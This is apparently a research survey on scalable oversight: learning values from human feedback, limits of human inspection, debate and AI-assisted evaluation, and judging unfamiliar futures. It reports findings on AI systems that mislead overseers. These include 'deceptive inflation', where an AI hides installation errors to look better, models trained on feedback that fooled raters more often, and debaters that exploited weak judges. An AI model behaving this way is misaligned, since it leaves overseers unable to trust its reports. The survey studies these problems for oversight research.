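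A chess program has simpler goals than a person and pursues them more effectively, so the AI must identify the operator very reliably before it applies the formula. The proposal's three contributors concede that it is unclear, even in principle, how to find all the computations running inside a neural network. They tried the method only on a toy problem with short lists of possible values, behaviours and environments. They also accept that if an AI fully pursued the simplest values that fit a person, it might produce an outcome that person would hate. They think a good fit is more likely, but that only tests can settle the question.

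### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

The other way keeps people's ratings but interprets them differently. When the diamond's owner approves footage from a faked camera, the owner believes the diamond is safe, so the approval is much better evidence that the owner values a safe diamond than that the owner values the footage itself. An AI that treats the approval as a rating of what the owner believed had happened can give a theft a low score, even though the footage looks the same.

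Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work this out for an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. Let *s* be the full sequence of events, *G*(*s*) its true value to the evaluator, and *o* what the evaluator sees. After seeing *o*, the evaluator gives each possible sequence a probability *B*(*s*|*o*), and so estimates the value as

*W*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s*|*o*) × *G*(*s*), added up over all sequences *s*.

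When the evaluator is shown *o* and *o*′, they prefer *o* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−β(*W*(*o*) − *W*(*o*′)))), where a larger β means more consistent choices. Ordinary training is based on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats *W* as *G* and produces an AI that makes things look good.

In one example, an AI installs software and can suppress error messages. The table uses made-up values. An evaluator who sees no message thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely.

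| What happens | What the evaluator sees | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds | A success message | 10 | 10 |
| It fails and the AI shows the error | An error message | −5 | −5 |
| It fails and the AI hides the error | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| The AI doesn't try | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

If half of all installations succeed, an AI that shows its errors is worth 2.5 on average and appears to be worth that much. An AI that hides them is worth 2 but appears to be worth 3.5, so ordinary training teaches the AI to hide errors. Showing errors would look better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

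Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The AI raises its apparent score by increasing the evaluator's overestimates. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value to correct an underestimate. In their example, a doctoral student spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done well, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Someone planning a city might similarly spend a hospital's budget on showing evaluators that the hospital works. Lang and colleagues prove that an AI that maximises apparent value but falls short of the best true value must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly optimal AI that doesn't maximise appearances. The proof assumes that each sequence of events always produces the same observations.

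If the AI knows *B*, it can look for values that would explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. Several sets of values may explain the choices equally well, all of the form *G* + *G*′ + *c*, where *c* is a constant and *G*′ averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs after every possible observation. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely, a rating of 10 fits a value of 10 for each, but it also fits 40 with the messages off and −20 with them on. An AI that settled on the second pair would switch the messages off, even if its model of the evaluator's beliefs were perfect.

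Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated evaluators in two installation tasks, each with two settings. Ordinary training never produced the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs produced it in three of the four cases, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the AI still hid its errors. The researchers also constructed a case in which some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does.

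The AI may also be slightly wrong about *B*. If the feedback would otherwise determine *G* up to a constant, small enough errors in *B* cause only small errors in *G*, but a given error in *B* matters more when the observations are less informative to the evaluator. Suppose there are two possible sequences, and the evaluator thinks the first has a 90% chance after one observation and a 10% chance after another. An AI that assumes 91% and 9% will underestimate the difference in value between the sequences by about 2%. If the evaluator's probabilities are instead 51% and 49% and the AI assumes 52% and 48%, it will infer only half the difference.

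### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes people's beliefs through features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", because people watching a robot don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. In a 2017 experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. An AI with a model of their beliefs could attribute the approval to grasping and learn to grasp.

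Each feature *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, which says how much the person likes it. If *tᵢ* is how strongly the feature is really present and *bᵢ* is how strongly the person believes it is present, then

- true value = Σ *tᵢwᵢ*,
- the person's rating = Σ *bᵢwᵢ*.

The AI finds the weights from the person's ratings and the features the person believes each outcome has, then applies those weights to the features an outcome actually has. In Lang and Forré's example, a child called Alice rates four stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4. Only one set of weights fits: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The AI can now score any story with these four features.

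This works whenever the features of every possible history are weighted sums of the features that the person believed were present in the examples. If nothing else is known about the weights, it works only then. The condition fails if a feature can occur in the world but the person never notices it in any example. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a reviewer who approves a program without noticing a security flaw. If the reviewer never notices such a flaw in any program, the ratings provide no evidence about its weight, and the AI might even infer that flaws are good.

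An AI can infer how much a flaw matters to a reviewer from a single example in which the reviewer notices it. Suppose a reviewer gives 3 to a valid program that seems free of flaws and −5 to another valid program with an obvious flaw. The flaw's weight must then be −8. If the AI detects a flaw that the reviewer missed in the first program, it can correct that program's score from 3 to −5. But the reviewer has to notice a flaw in at least one example, and this is much harder when judging a distant future, because some possible harms may involve features that nobody today could notice in any example.

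It also helps to know which situations a person treats as alike. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand and a button on a board of four squares, which allows 16 arrangements. The evaluator cares only whether the hand and button share a square, are in neighbouring squares or are diagonally apart, and watches from an angle that hides the difference between up and down. An AI that allows a separate value for each arrangement cannot recover the evaluator's values, because it might give +1 to pressing the button in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image, and the two would cancel out in every rating. An AI that gives mirrored and rotated arrangements the same value, and knows that only pressing can matter, recovers the values exactly. But if an evaluator did care which way up the board was, an AI making the same assumption would miss it.

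Nobody has a full list of the features people use to judge outcomes. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute list is enough if two conditions hold. The first is that a single linear rule converts its features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believed. The second is that the ratings are enough to determine the true values when the substitute features are used. They suggest using the internal activity of a large general-purpose AI model as the substitute features. One version of the model would read the full record, while another would share the evaluator's blind spots. The AI would learn from the ratings how to weight the second version's activity, then apply those weights to the first version's.

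To get the second version, developers could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable copy from earlier in its training. Lang and Forré say their "most precarious assumption" is that this version can be built, and they ran no experiments. An instruction may change a model's answers without changing its internal activity. Other researchers have sometimes detected from that activity that a statement is false even while the model asserts it.

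### Standards that agree until something new happens

A predictive model may contain several candidates for "what people value". Knowing what people choose helps predict sales, and knowing what they say they want helps predict their New Year's resolutions. Predicting their regrets may require knowing what they would endorse after thinking it over. Food is better than hunger by all three standards. The standards conflict over an app that people use for six hours a day and wish they didn't, and they might conflict far more over technology that changes what people want. The model's accuracy doesn't determine which standard is right.

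People's actions show only a small part of what they care about, so an AI has to predict the rest. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. People's mistaken beliefs make it harder. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that an AI cannot learn both a person's values and how that person chooses unless it makes further assumptions. For example, the person who approved of the robot hand may have wanted it to grasp the ball and misjudged the picture, or may have liked the hand where it was.

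Assumptions about people's beliefs can still be useful if beliefs are easier to describe than values. For example, showing viewers a video from another angle can test whether they mistook a hand in front of a ball for a hand grasping it, but no similar test shows which of two measures of happiness is right.

An AI that is unsure which standard is right could choose plans that do reasonably well under all of them. Ana's implant scores 9 for satisfaction and 1 for progress, so a plan that scores 7 for both would be safer. This protects her only if at least one standard gives the implant a lower score for what it would take away. The AI would also reject a good plan whenever one mistaken standard gave it a low score.

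The AI could also ask Maria about the implant, though she would still be answering about a life that nobody has lived. The AI can choose which facts to ask about by looking at where the remaining standards disagree, which eases the relevance problem. If each question halved the number of standards, twenty questions could reduce a million standards to one.

### Checking the standard

Once the AI has a standard, it can score millions of predicted worlds without showing any to a person, so the evaluator no longer faces the search problem. But someone has to check the standard first, and checking it by looking at the worlds it ranks highest would bring the search problem back.

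People could instead check it on small cases, such as everyday decisions left out of the training. As with spot checks of a predicted world, a few thousand random cases would probably expose any common error, and people would have to review them only once rather than for every plan. However, they would learn little about its accuracy in worlds unlike those cases, and searching for high-scoring plans favours outcomes that an imperfect score rates too highly.

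A standard made of named features is easier to check. A programmer who reads that a security flaw counts for −8 and a syntax error for −50 can see that something is wrong without looking at any program. The version based on a model's internal activity lacks this advantage because its weights apply to thousands of unnamed numbers. People would need a way to translate those numbers and would have to trust the translation.

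Some mistakes would remain even if people could read every weight. If someone values the happiness of her ancestors' ghosts and there are no ghosts, an AI could ignore that value, keep up the rituals she performs for them, or look for what she cared about in the ghosts, such as loyalty to her family. A more accurate model of the world isn't enough to determine which of these she would want. She would have to decide that herself, though she could do so without inspecting a whole world.

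## Whether people can be directed to the facts that matter

An AI can learn how much a reviewer dislikes security flaws only if the reviewer notices at least one. Spot checks, debates and narrow questions also depend on a person recognising an important fact when it comes up. Researchers have measured how often people do this, alone and with AI help, mostly on tasks where somebody already knows the right answer.

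### Looking without help

Radiologists search images for a living, so they provide a good test of unaided inspection. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, in five sets of scans. Each set had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. In the last set, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

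*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five such studies in radiology, some of which used medically important findings, such as a large breast mass. These may be a fairer test of radiologists than a gorilla, which nobody expects to see in a lung. Finding one abnormality can also make a radiologist less likely to notice another. Someone inspecting a predicted city for hunger might similarly look at a street with a police checkpoint on every corner and report only that the shops were full.

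People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards. Targets are often rarer outside the laboratory. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts them at well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

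An evaluator who misses 30% of defects needs 427 random spot checks for a 95% chance of finding one that affects one place in a hundred, compared with 299 for an evaluator who misses none. The miss rate may be even higher for a defect that affects one place in a million, which is far rarer than any in these experiments.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one team, including having two people search together, forcing searchers to slow down and adding some common targets. The only attempt that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but this also led to more false alarms.

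In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, AI help looks promising, because a person directed to ten places worth examining has less time to get bored than one who must look through ten thousand. The radiologists had a different problem, because they were concentrating on nodules and needed someone to tell them what else to look for.

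### Early tests of AI help

Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels in steps. It summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. A person rating one step only had to compare a short text with the somewhat longer one it was based on, so raters could train the model without reading the books. The final summaries were usually worse than those written by people, but about 5% were as good. The method can lose a detail on page 12 that becomes important only on page 300.

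Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The tests also suggested that the models could detect some flaws they failed to describe in a critique. McAleese and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, which looks for mistakes in the output of other models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critic did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

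Early debate experiments often hid information from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue about a story that they could read and the judge could not. Human judges picked the correct answer from two options 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and tried a wider range of tasks. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on.

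The story hidden from Khan and colleagues' judges resembles a predicted world that only the AI has examined. But the judges could rely on the debaters' quotations because software checked them against the story. People would first need an equally reliable way to quote from the model that predicts the world, which is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

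Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. The researchers had trusted labels for every sentence. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time. An AI checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, and its confidence estimates were fairly reliable.

Jain and colleagues used those estimates to decide which sentences people should check. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote among several people. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

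This is direct evidence that an AI can send people to where their judgement is most useful. However, the figures imply that the checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences that people would never review. Even if people had reviewed the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5%. Likewise, a predictive model that was confidently wrong about one district of a city would direct evaluators away from that district.

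The researchers then tested which parts of the checker's work helped people rate the doubtful sentences. Showing search results and selected quotations from web pages raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Most other kinds of help, including the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence, gave no reliable improvement. People who saw the reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided people when the checker was right, but worse when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right and did not lower it when the checker was wrong. When several people saw this evidence and voted on the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

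The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided people were 82.7% accurate on the full set, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing people everything lowered their accuracy. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore make experienced evaluators less accurate.

Pointing to evidence also worked in a court setting. A court can issue a default judgment when someone being sued does not respond, but a reviewer must first check that the claim meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers whose AI assistant gave citations were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate, with accuracy based on 204 paired comparisons. For one class of major errors, the share of correct rejections rose by 33 points. These reviewers already had a list of requirements, whereas someone judging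 a city in 2060 would first have to work out what to check.

The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment came from web pages that the checker had not written. In a predicted city, the same AI might produce both the claim and the evidence for it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues got more discouraging results in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They told people that an AI was right most of the time but not always, and gave them hard questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's answer was right 75% of the time. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they talked with the AI, but they would have done better by copying its answers.

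In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also saw a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up for checking its answer. The list is very close to the help needed for the relevance problem, but it did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions on the lists were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. The model was from 2023, so a current one might do better.

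Twenty minutes of online research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Better suggestions might not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that whenever people confirmed one of the AI's claims, they also became surer of its conclusion. People could come to trust a misleading description of a future in the same way if most of its details were true.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people in the main study, but two of them scored higher than anyone in that study. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but the result gives some reason to let evaluators examine the evidence before they see the AI's answer.

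Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people talking with an AI had done better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who talked with the AI for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The participants may have originally succeeded by answering the questions they knew and copying the AI on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the AI knows everything they know.

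### Helpers that mislead

An AI trained to win approval may learn to make its mistakes harder to see. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models with human-feedback methods on reading questions and programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Wen and colleagues did not try to train deceptive models, but the training made the models more convincing and no more accurate. People became more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

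*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on questions without a known answer, using 18,978 text conversations across four experiments. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours researching them. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

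Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. In the first experiment, it wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters. People could therefore weaken a persuasive adviser by limiting how much it writes, but this would also prevent an honest adviser from fully explaining a complicated future.

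The experiment suggests that a person's opinion of a future could depend a good deal on which side the AI argues. It does not show whether AI is better at persuading people of truths or of falsehoods.

### Adding an opponent

Debate is meant to deal with this by giving both sides an equally capable advocate, and some evidence suggests it can. Recchia and colleagues note that in Khan and colleagues' work, when an AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser and so became less accurate. When two AI systems argued against each other, making both more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

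Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. Their experiments involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each debate, the researchers wrote one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for them, speaking three times each in up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Instead of a debate, some judges heard a single AI argue for one of the two statements.

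| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

Debate helped people correct themselves, but a single adviser did not. The votes gave the best results, though Carro and colleagues calculated them by regrouping judgments from the other debate experiments. Letting the judges discuss a debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

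More than half of the 16-point gain for single judges only brought them up to chance, since guessing would be right half the time. They were still wrong 42% of the time. The judges with a single adviser started ten points higher and so had fewer mistakes to correct.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of which judgments to trust. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Judges were that confident in only 27.6% of cases. Someone could act on those judgments and send the rest back for further debate, but one in four of the confident judgments would still be wrong.

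Other tests of opposing arguments have been less successful. Jain and colleagues showed people two complete cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", and found no improvement. The arguments didn't help people when the checker was right or hurt them when it was wrong, so people may have ignored the arguments. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave some people arguments for both answers. These people were not reliably more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong.

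The format may explain part of the difference. Carro and colleagues' debaters could answer each other over several rounds, while the other two experiments gave people a pair of fixed arguments. A rebuttal can direct a judge to the weak point in a case, which someone reading two fixed arguments has to find alone. Jain and colleagues' raters could also search the web themselves, so a debate had less to add.

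People can judge only a few of the debates in a large search, so AI would have to judge the rest. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. When the researchers gave the judges no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges were older than the strongest models available in late 2026.

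AI judges that discussed a debate often conformed to the majority. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. Panels that mixed different models did better, with minority judges giving up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

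Debaters trained to win may also behave differently from those in the human experiments. Carro and colleagues, who gave their debaters no such training, cite work in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite the first evidence that training through debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than a standard method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

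The human debates were also short. The debaters had at most 600 words between them, too few for an obfuscated argument that hides one false step among thousands.

### When output outruns inspection

Some organisations already produce more with AI than their staff can carefully inspect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. The company met the goal after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of proposed changes as AI-authored.

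Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more of the changes than people did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

The rates at which developers later reversed changes or fixed them stayed flat, which is evidence against a collapse in quality. Automated review may have caught the problems, or the AI-written code may have been good enough. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so these figures would exclude any flaw that stayed hidden until after April 2026. Other companies might also see different results, because this company set no usage limits on its AI tools and its developers chose when to start using them.

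People can also check an AI's work while it is in progress. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that observed eight people using a spreadsheet agent that worked in steps. They liked the steps but struggled to judge the agent's choices or predict how a correction would affect later steps. The researchers then built PISTA, an agent that pauses at each important change, explains it and shows the formula. The user can question the step, correct it or try an alternative without losing the original.

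Sixteen people tried both PISTA and an ordinary agent. With PISTA, they found an average of 2.12 problems per session instead of 1.75, and they could explain much more fully what the agent had done, but they completed about the same share of the task correctly (53% compared with 50%). They also said they trusted PISTA more, and one participant felt less need to check its work thoroughly as a result. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement in the finished spreadsheets, but it would be a poor outcome if a tool meant to help people find mistakes increased their trust more than their accuracy.

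In mathematics, people depend less on expert review when software can check a proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) announced results on ten long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that a 249-page manuscript came with complete proofs of all ten in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step.

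A reader who trusts the software does not have to check the reasoning in those 249 pages. They still have to confirm that the formal statement of each theorem means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Lean solves the search problem for these results and leaves people a small part they can understand.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Software can check only those with formal proofs, so the rest depend on expert review, which is slower. If each manuscript took a week, one expert would need about 14 years to review all 722.

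Software could check that a predicted city's budget adds up, but it couldn't check most claims about the city. For example, it couldn't check that the city would be a good place to live, because nobody has written a formal definition of one.

Researchers would also struggle to find out which kind of help works best for judging such a city. Jain and colleagues could count their raters' mistakes because they had a trusted label for every sentence, and Carro and colleagues knew which statement in each debate was true. Nobody has the right answers for a city in 2060, so if evaluators approved more plans after a debate than after reading quotations, researchers could not tell whether the debate had made them more accurate or only more lenient.

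The people in these experiments also had most of the concepts they needed. A radiologist knows what a lung should look like, and a debater can explain mirror life in a few sentences. Someone evaluating life in 2125 might lack the concepts to understand it, and so could be shown the right fact and still not know whether to welcome it.

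## Whether people today can judge an unfamiliar future

A person from 1800 who read an accurate description of a modern intensive care unit might think it was a torture chamber, where strangers cut people open, push tubes down their throats and tie them to machines. Learning that most patients want the treatment and that many go home afterwards would probably change that person's mind. Some other unfamiliar futures would stay hard to judge no matter how many facts people had, because they would first need a new concept or have to settle a moral question.

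### What makes a future unfamiliar

To explore cases where people don't know how something works, Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines inside the neurons of a man named Bob. Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because a machine altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. An AI may attribute this answer to chance, since Alice couldn't have explained it any better if Bob's brain had been ordinary. But if she asks for the capital of France and he says "Paris", her explanation is that he learned it and is answering honestly. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and works out the answer itself, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that he learned it at school.

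To judge this outcome, Alice would need to know who controls the machines, whether Bob agreed to them and whether he can have them removed, but she wouldn't need to understand the machines themselves. Christiano and colleagues don't plan to ask for all of this. Their proposal would not require an AI to report machines that fill someone's neurons but are currently doing little, although many evaluators would want to know that somebody could switch them on.

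People sometimes lack a concept that the AI has, but their old word can remain useful even if the theory behind it is false. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such clusters, the AI should say that miasma was present. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should say that miasma was not the cause.

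The miasma theory stops being useful when a decision depends on what it gets wrong. Suppose the overseers must choose between a smelly hospital whose staff wash their hands and a perfumed one whose staff don't. Asking which has less miasma gives no clear answer, because the perfumed hospital smells better but the smelly one has fewer infections. More facts about smells wouldn't help. The overseers need the idea that something invisible can pass from hand to hand, which a teacher could explain in an afternoon. Some of the concepts needed to judge life in 2125 may take years to learn, and some may be beyond any human.

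Moral status can be uncertain too. Christiano and colleagues note that judging whether an alien form of life has moral value might require concepts and conceptual clarity that people don't yet have. Wei Dai imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that apparently sentient creatures have evolved in it, and asks whether the player may shut the game down. The answer might depend on whether the player saves the game first or ever intends to resume it, and on whether identical creatures are living in another copy.

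The player could read every line of the program and still not know the answers. A better understanding of consciousness might show whether the creatures feel anything. But even a player who was certain that they did would face the moral question of whether deleting one of two identical copies harms anyone. Dai points out that leaving the game running forever to avoid the question could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

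Finally, the people in a predicted future may have different values from ours. Suppose that in 2125 everyone shares every thought through an implant and considers private thoughts rude. They are healthy, understand how people lived in 2026, and pity the people who lived that way. It would help to know whether they came to think this way through a century of open argument or because a government altered children's brains. But an evaluator who knew the whole history would still have to decide, as a moral question, how much weight to give their approval of their own way of life.

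### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know the value of some experiences before having them. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (Paul 2014), she asks her audience to imagine having one chance to become vampires who drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. They would gain immortality, speed and strength. All their friends and relatives have already done it and say it is wonderful. In a later version, in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019), the chooser has toured castles in Romania and questioned Dracula's followers, who think the choice is easy.

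According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they couldn't have imagined without it, such as the taste of durian, a pungent fruit. In Paul's framework, a transformative experience, such as becoming a vampire, also changes the person, including what they care about.

This is a problem for the usual way of making a decision, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the value of being a vampire depends on what it is like, the chooser can't assign it a number, even with better estimates of the probabilities. Vampires also want different things from humans, so the chooser must decide whose preferences to use.

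Several philosophers have replied that the choice can still be rational. Richard Pettigrew treats the unknown value as another uncertainty. If 80 of 100 similar people rated the experience at +10 afterwards and 20 rated it at −20, the chooser could calculate an expected value of +4 without having to imagine the experience. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that people can rely on the testimony of those who have had the experience. The same year, Meena Krishnamurthy argued that people can rationally decide to have a child, one of Paul's main examples. Paul answered Pettigrew and two other critics in *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2015), discussing undefined values, preference change and mind control.

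Testimony is good evidence about whether to try durian, because eating it doesn't change what a person wants from food in general. It is weaker evidence about whether to become a vampire, because the +10 ratings all come from people who have already changed. If the change makes almost anyone love being a vampire, a friend's enthusiasm shows how the chooser would feel afterwards, but not whether a human has reason to want that. An evaluator judging life in 2125 has even less evidence, because nobody has lived then and any testimony is an AI's prediction of what people would say.

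Paul's argument applies only partly to an evaluator who won't live in the predicted world and has more to judge than how life there feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that when surgery gives someone a new sense, part of the resulting change comes from living in a society built mainly for people who can see and hear. A person who has always been deaf can learn a good deal about that part without knowing what hearing is like. Paul's argument is therefore strongest against approving a future mainly because living in it is said to feel wonderful.

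The same encyclopedia entry describes how love can transform a person little by little. Neither smiling at a new acquaintance nor having coffee together is transformative, and dinner is a small step after coffee. The delegation chain uses steps of this size so that each judge can picture the next. No one has to evaluate a life they can't imagine, but a person who would refuse to become a vampire overnight might still become one through many small changes that each seemed acceptable.

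### Idealised judges who disagree

If people today don't know enough to judge a future, an AI could try to predict what they would think if they did. Carlsmith examined this idea in 2021 as part of a theory that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. Under this theory, what is valuable for someone depends largely on how they are idealised.

No human brain could hold all the information relevant to judging an unfamiliar future, so Carlsmith imagines giving it to a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its ideal world, which is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. It says the result is something like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether the machines are conscious, it replies that the closest short answer is no.

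Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe, his idealised self, says would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has understood something precious or has lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about. If the question were about physics, he could test galaxy Joe's predictions. But on the theory he is examining, the idealised judgement makes the answer correct, so there is no separate fact about value to test it against. Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes would say that galaxy Joe is either right or wrong, but would still need a way to find out which.

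A less exotic example is a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too would call this brainwashing now, but would call it insight after reading the book. If the same technique could have persuaded her of anything, that would count against it. This test isn't conclusive, though, because children grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few people consider that brainwashing.

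A person's final values may also depend on the order of events, such as whether they read the novel before or after meeting a generous friend. The idealised person's approval of the process can't settle which order is better, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would also approve of the brainwashing. More copies of the person could check each step, but those copies would need checking too.

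One reader of Carlsmith's argument suggested starting with small improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction or ending a destructive conflict, and letting each slightly better judge choose the next one. The reader conceded that even these steps involve value judgements, and that the method becomes less useful once the obvious problems are gone. Another reader pointed out that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to this process, since it might discard something they consider worth fighting for.

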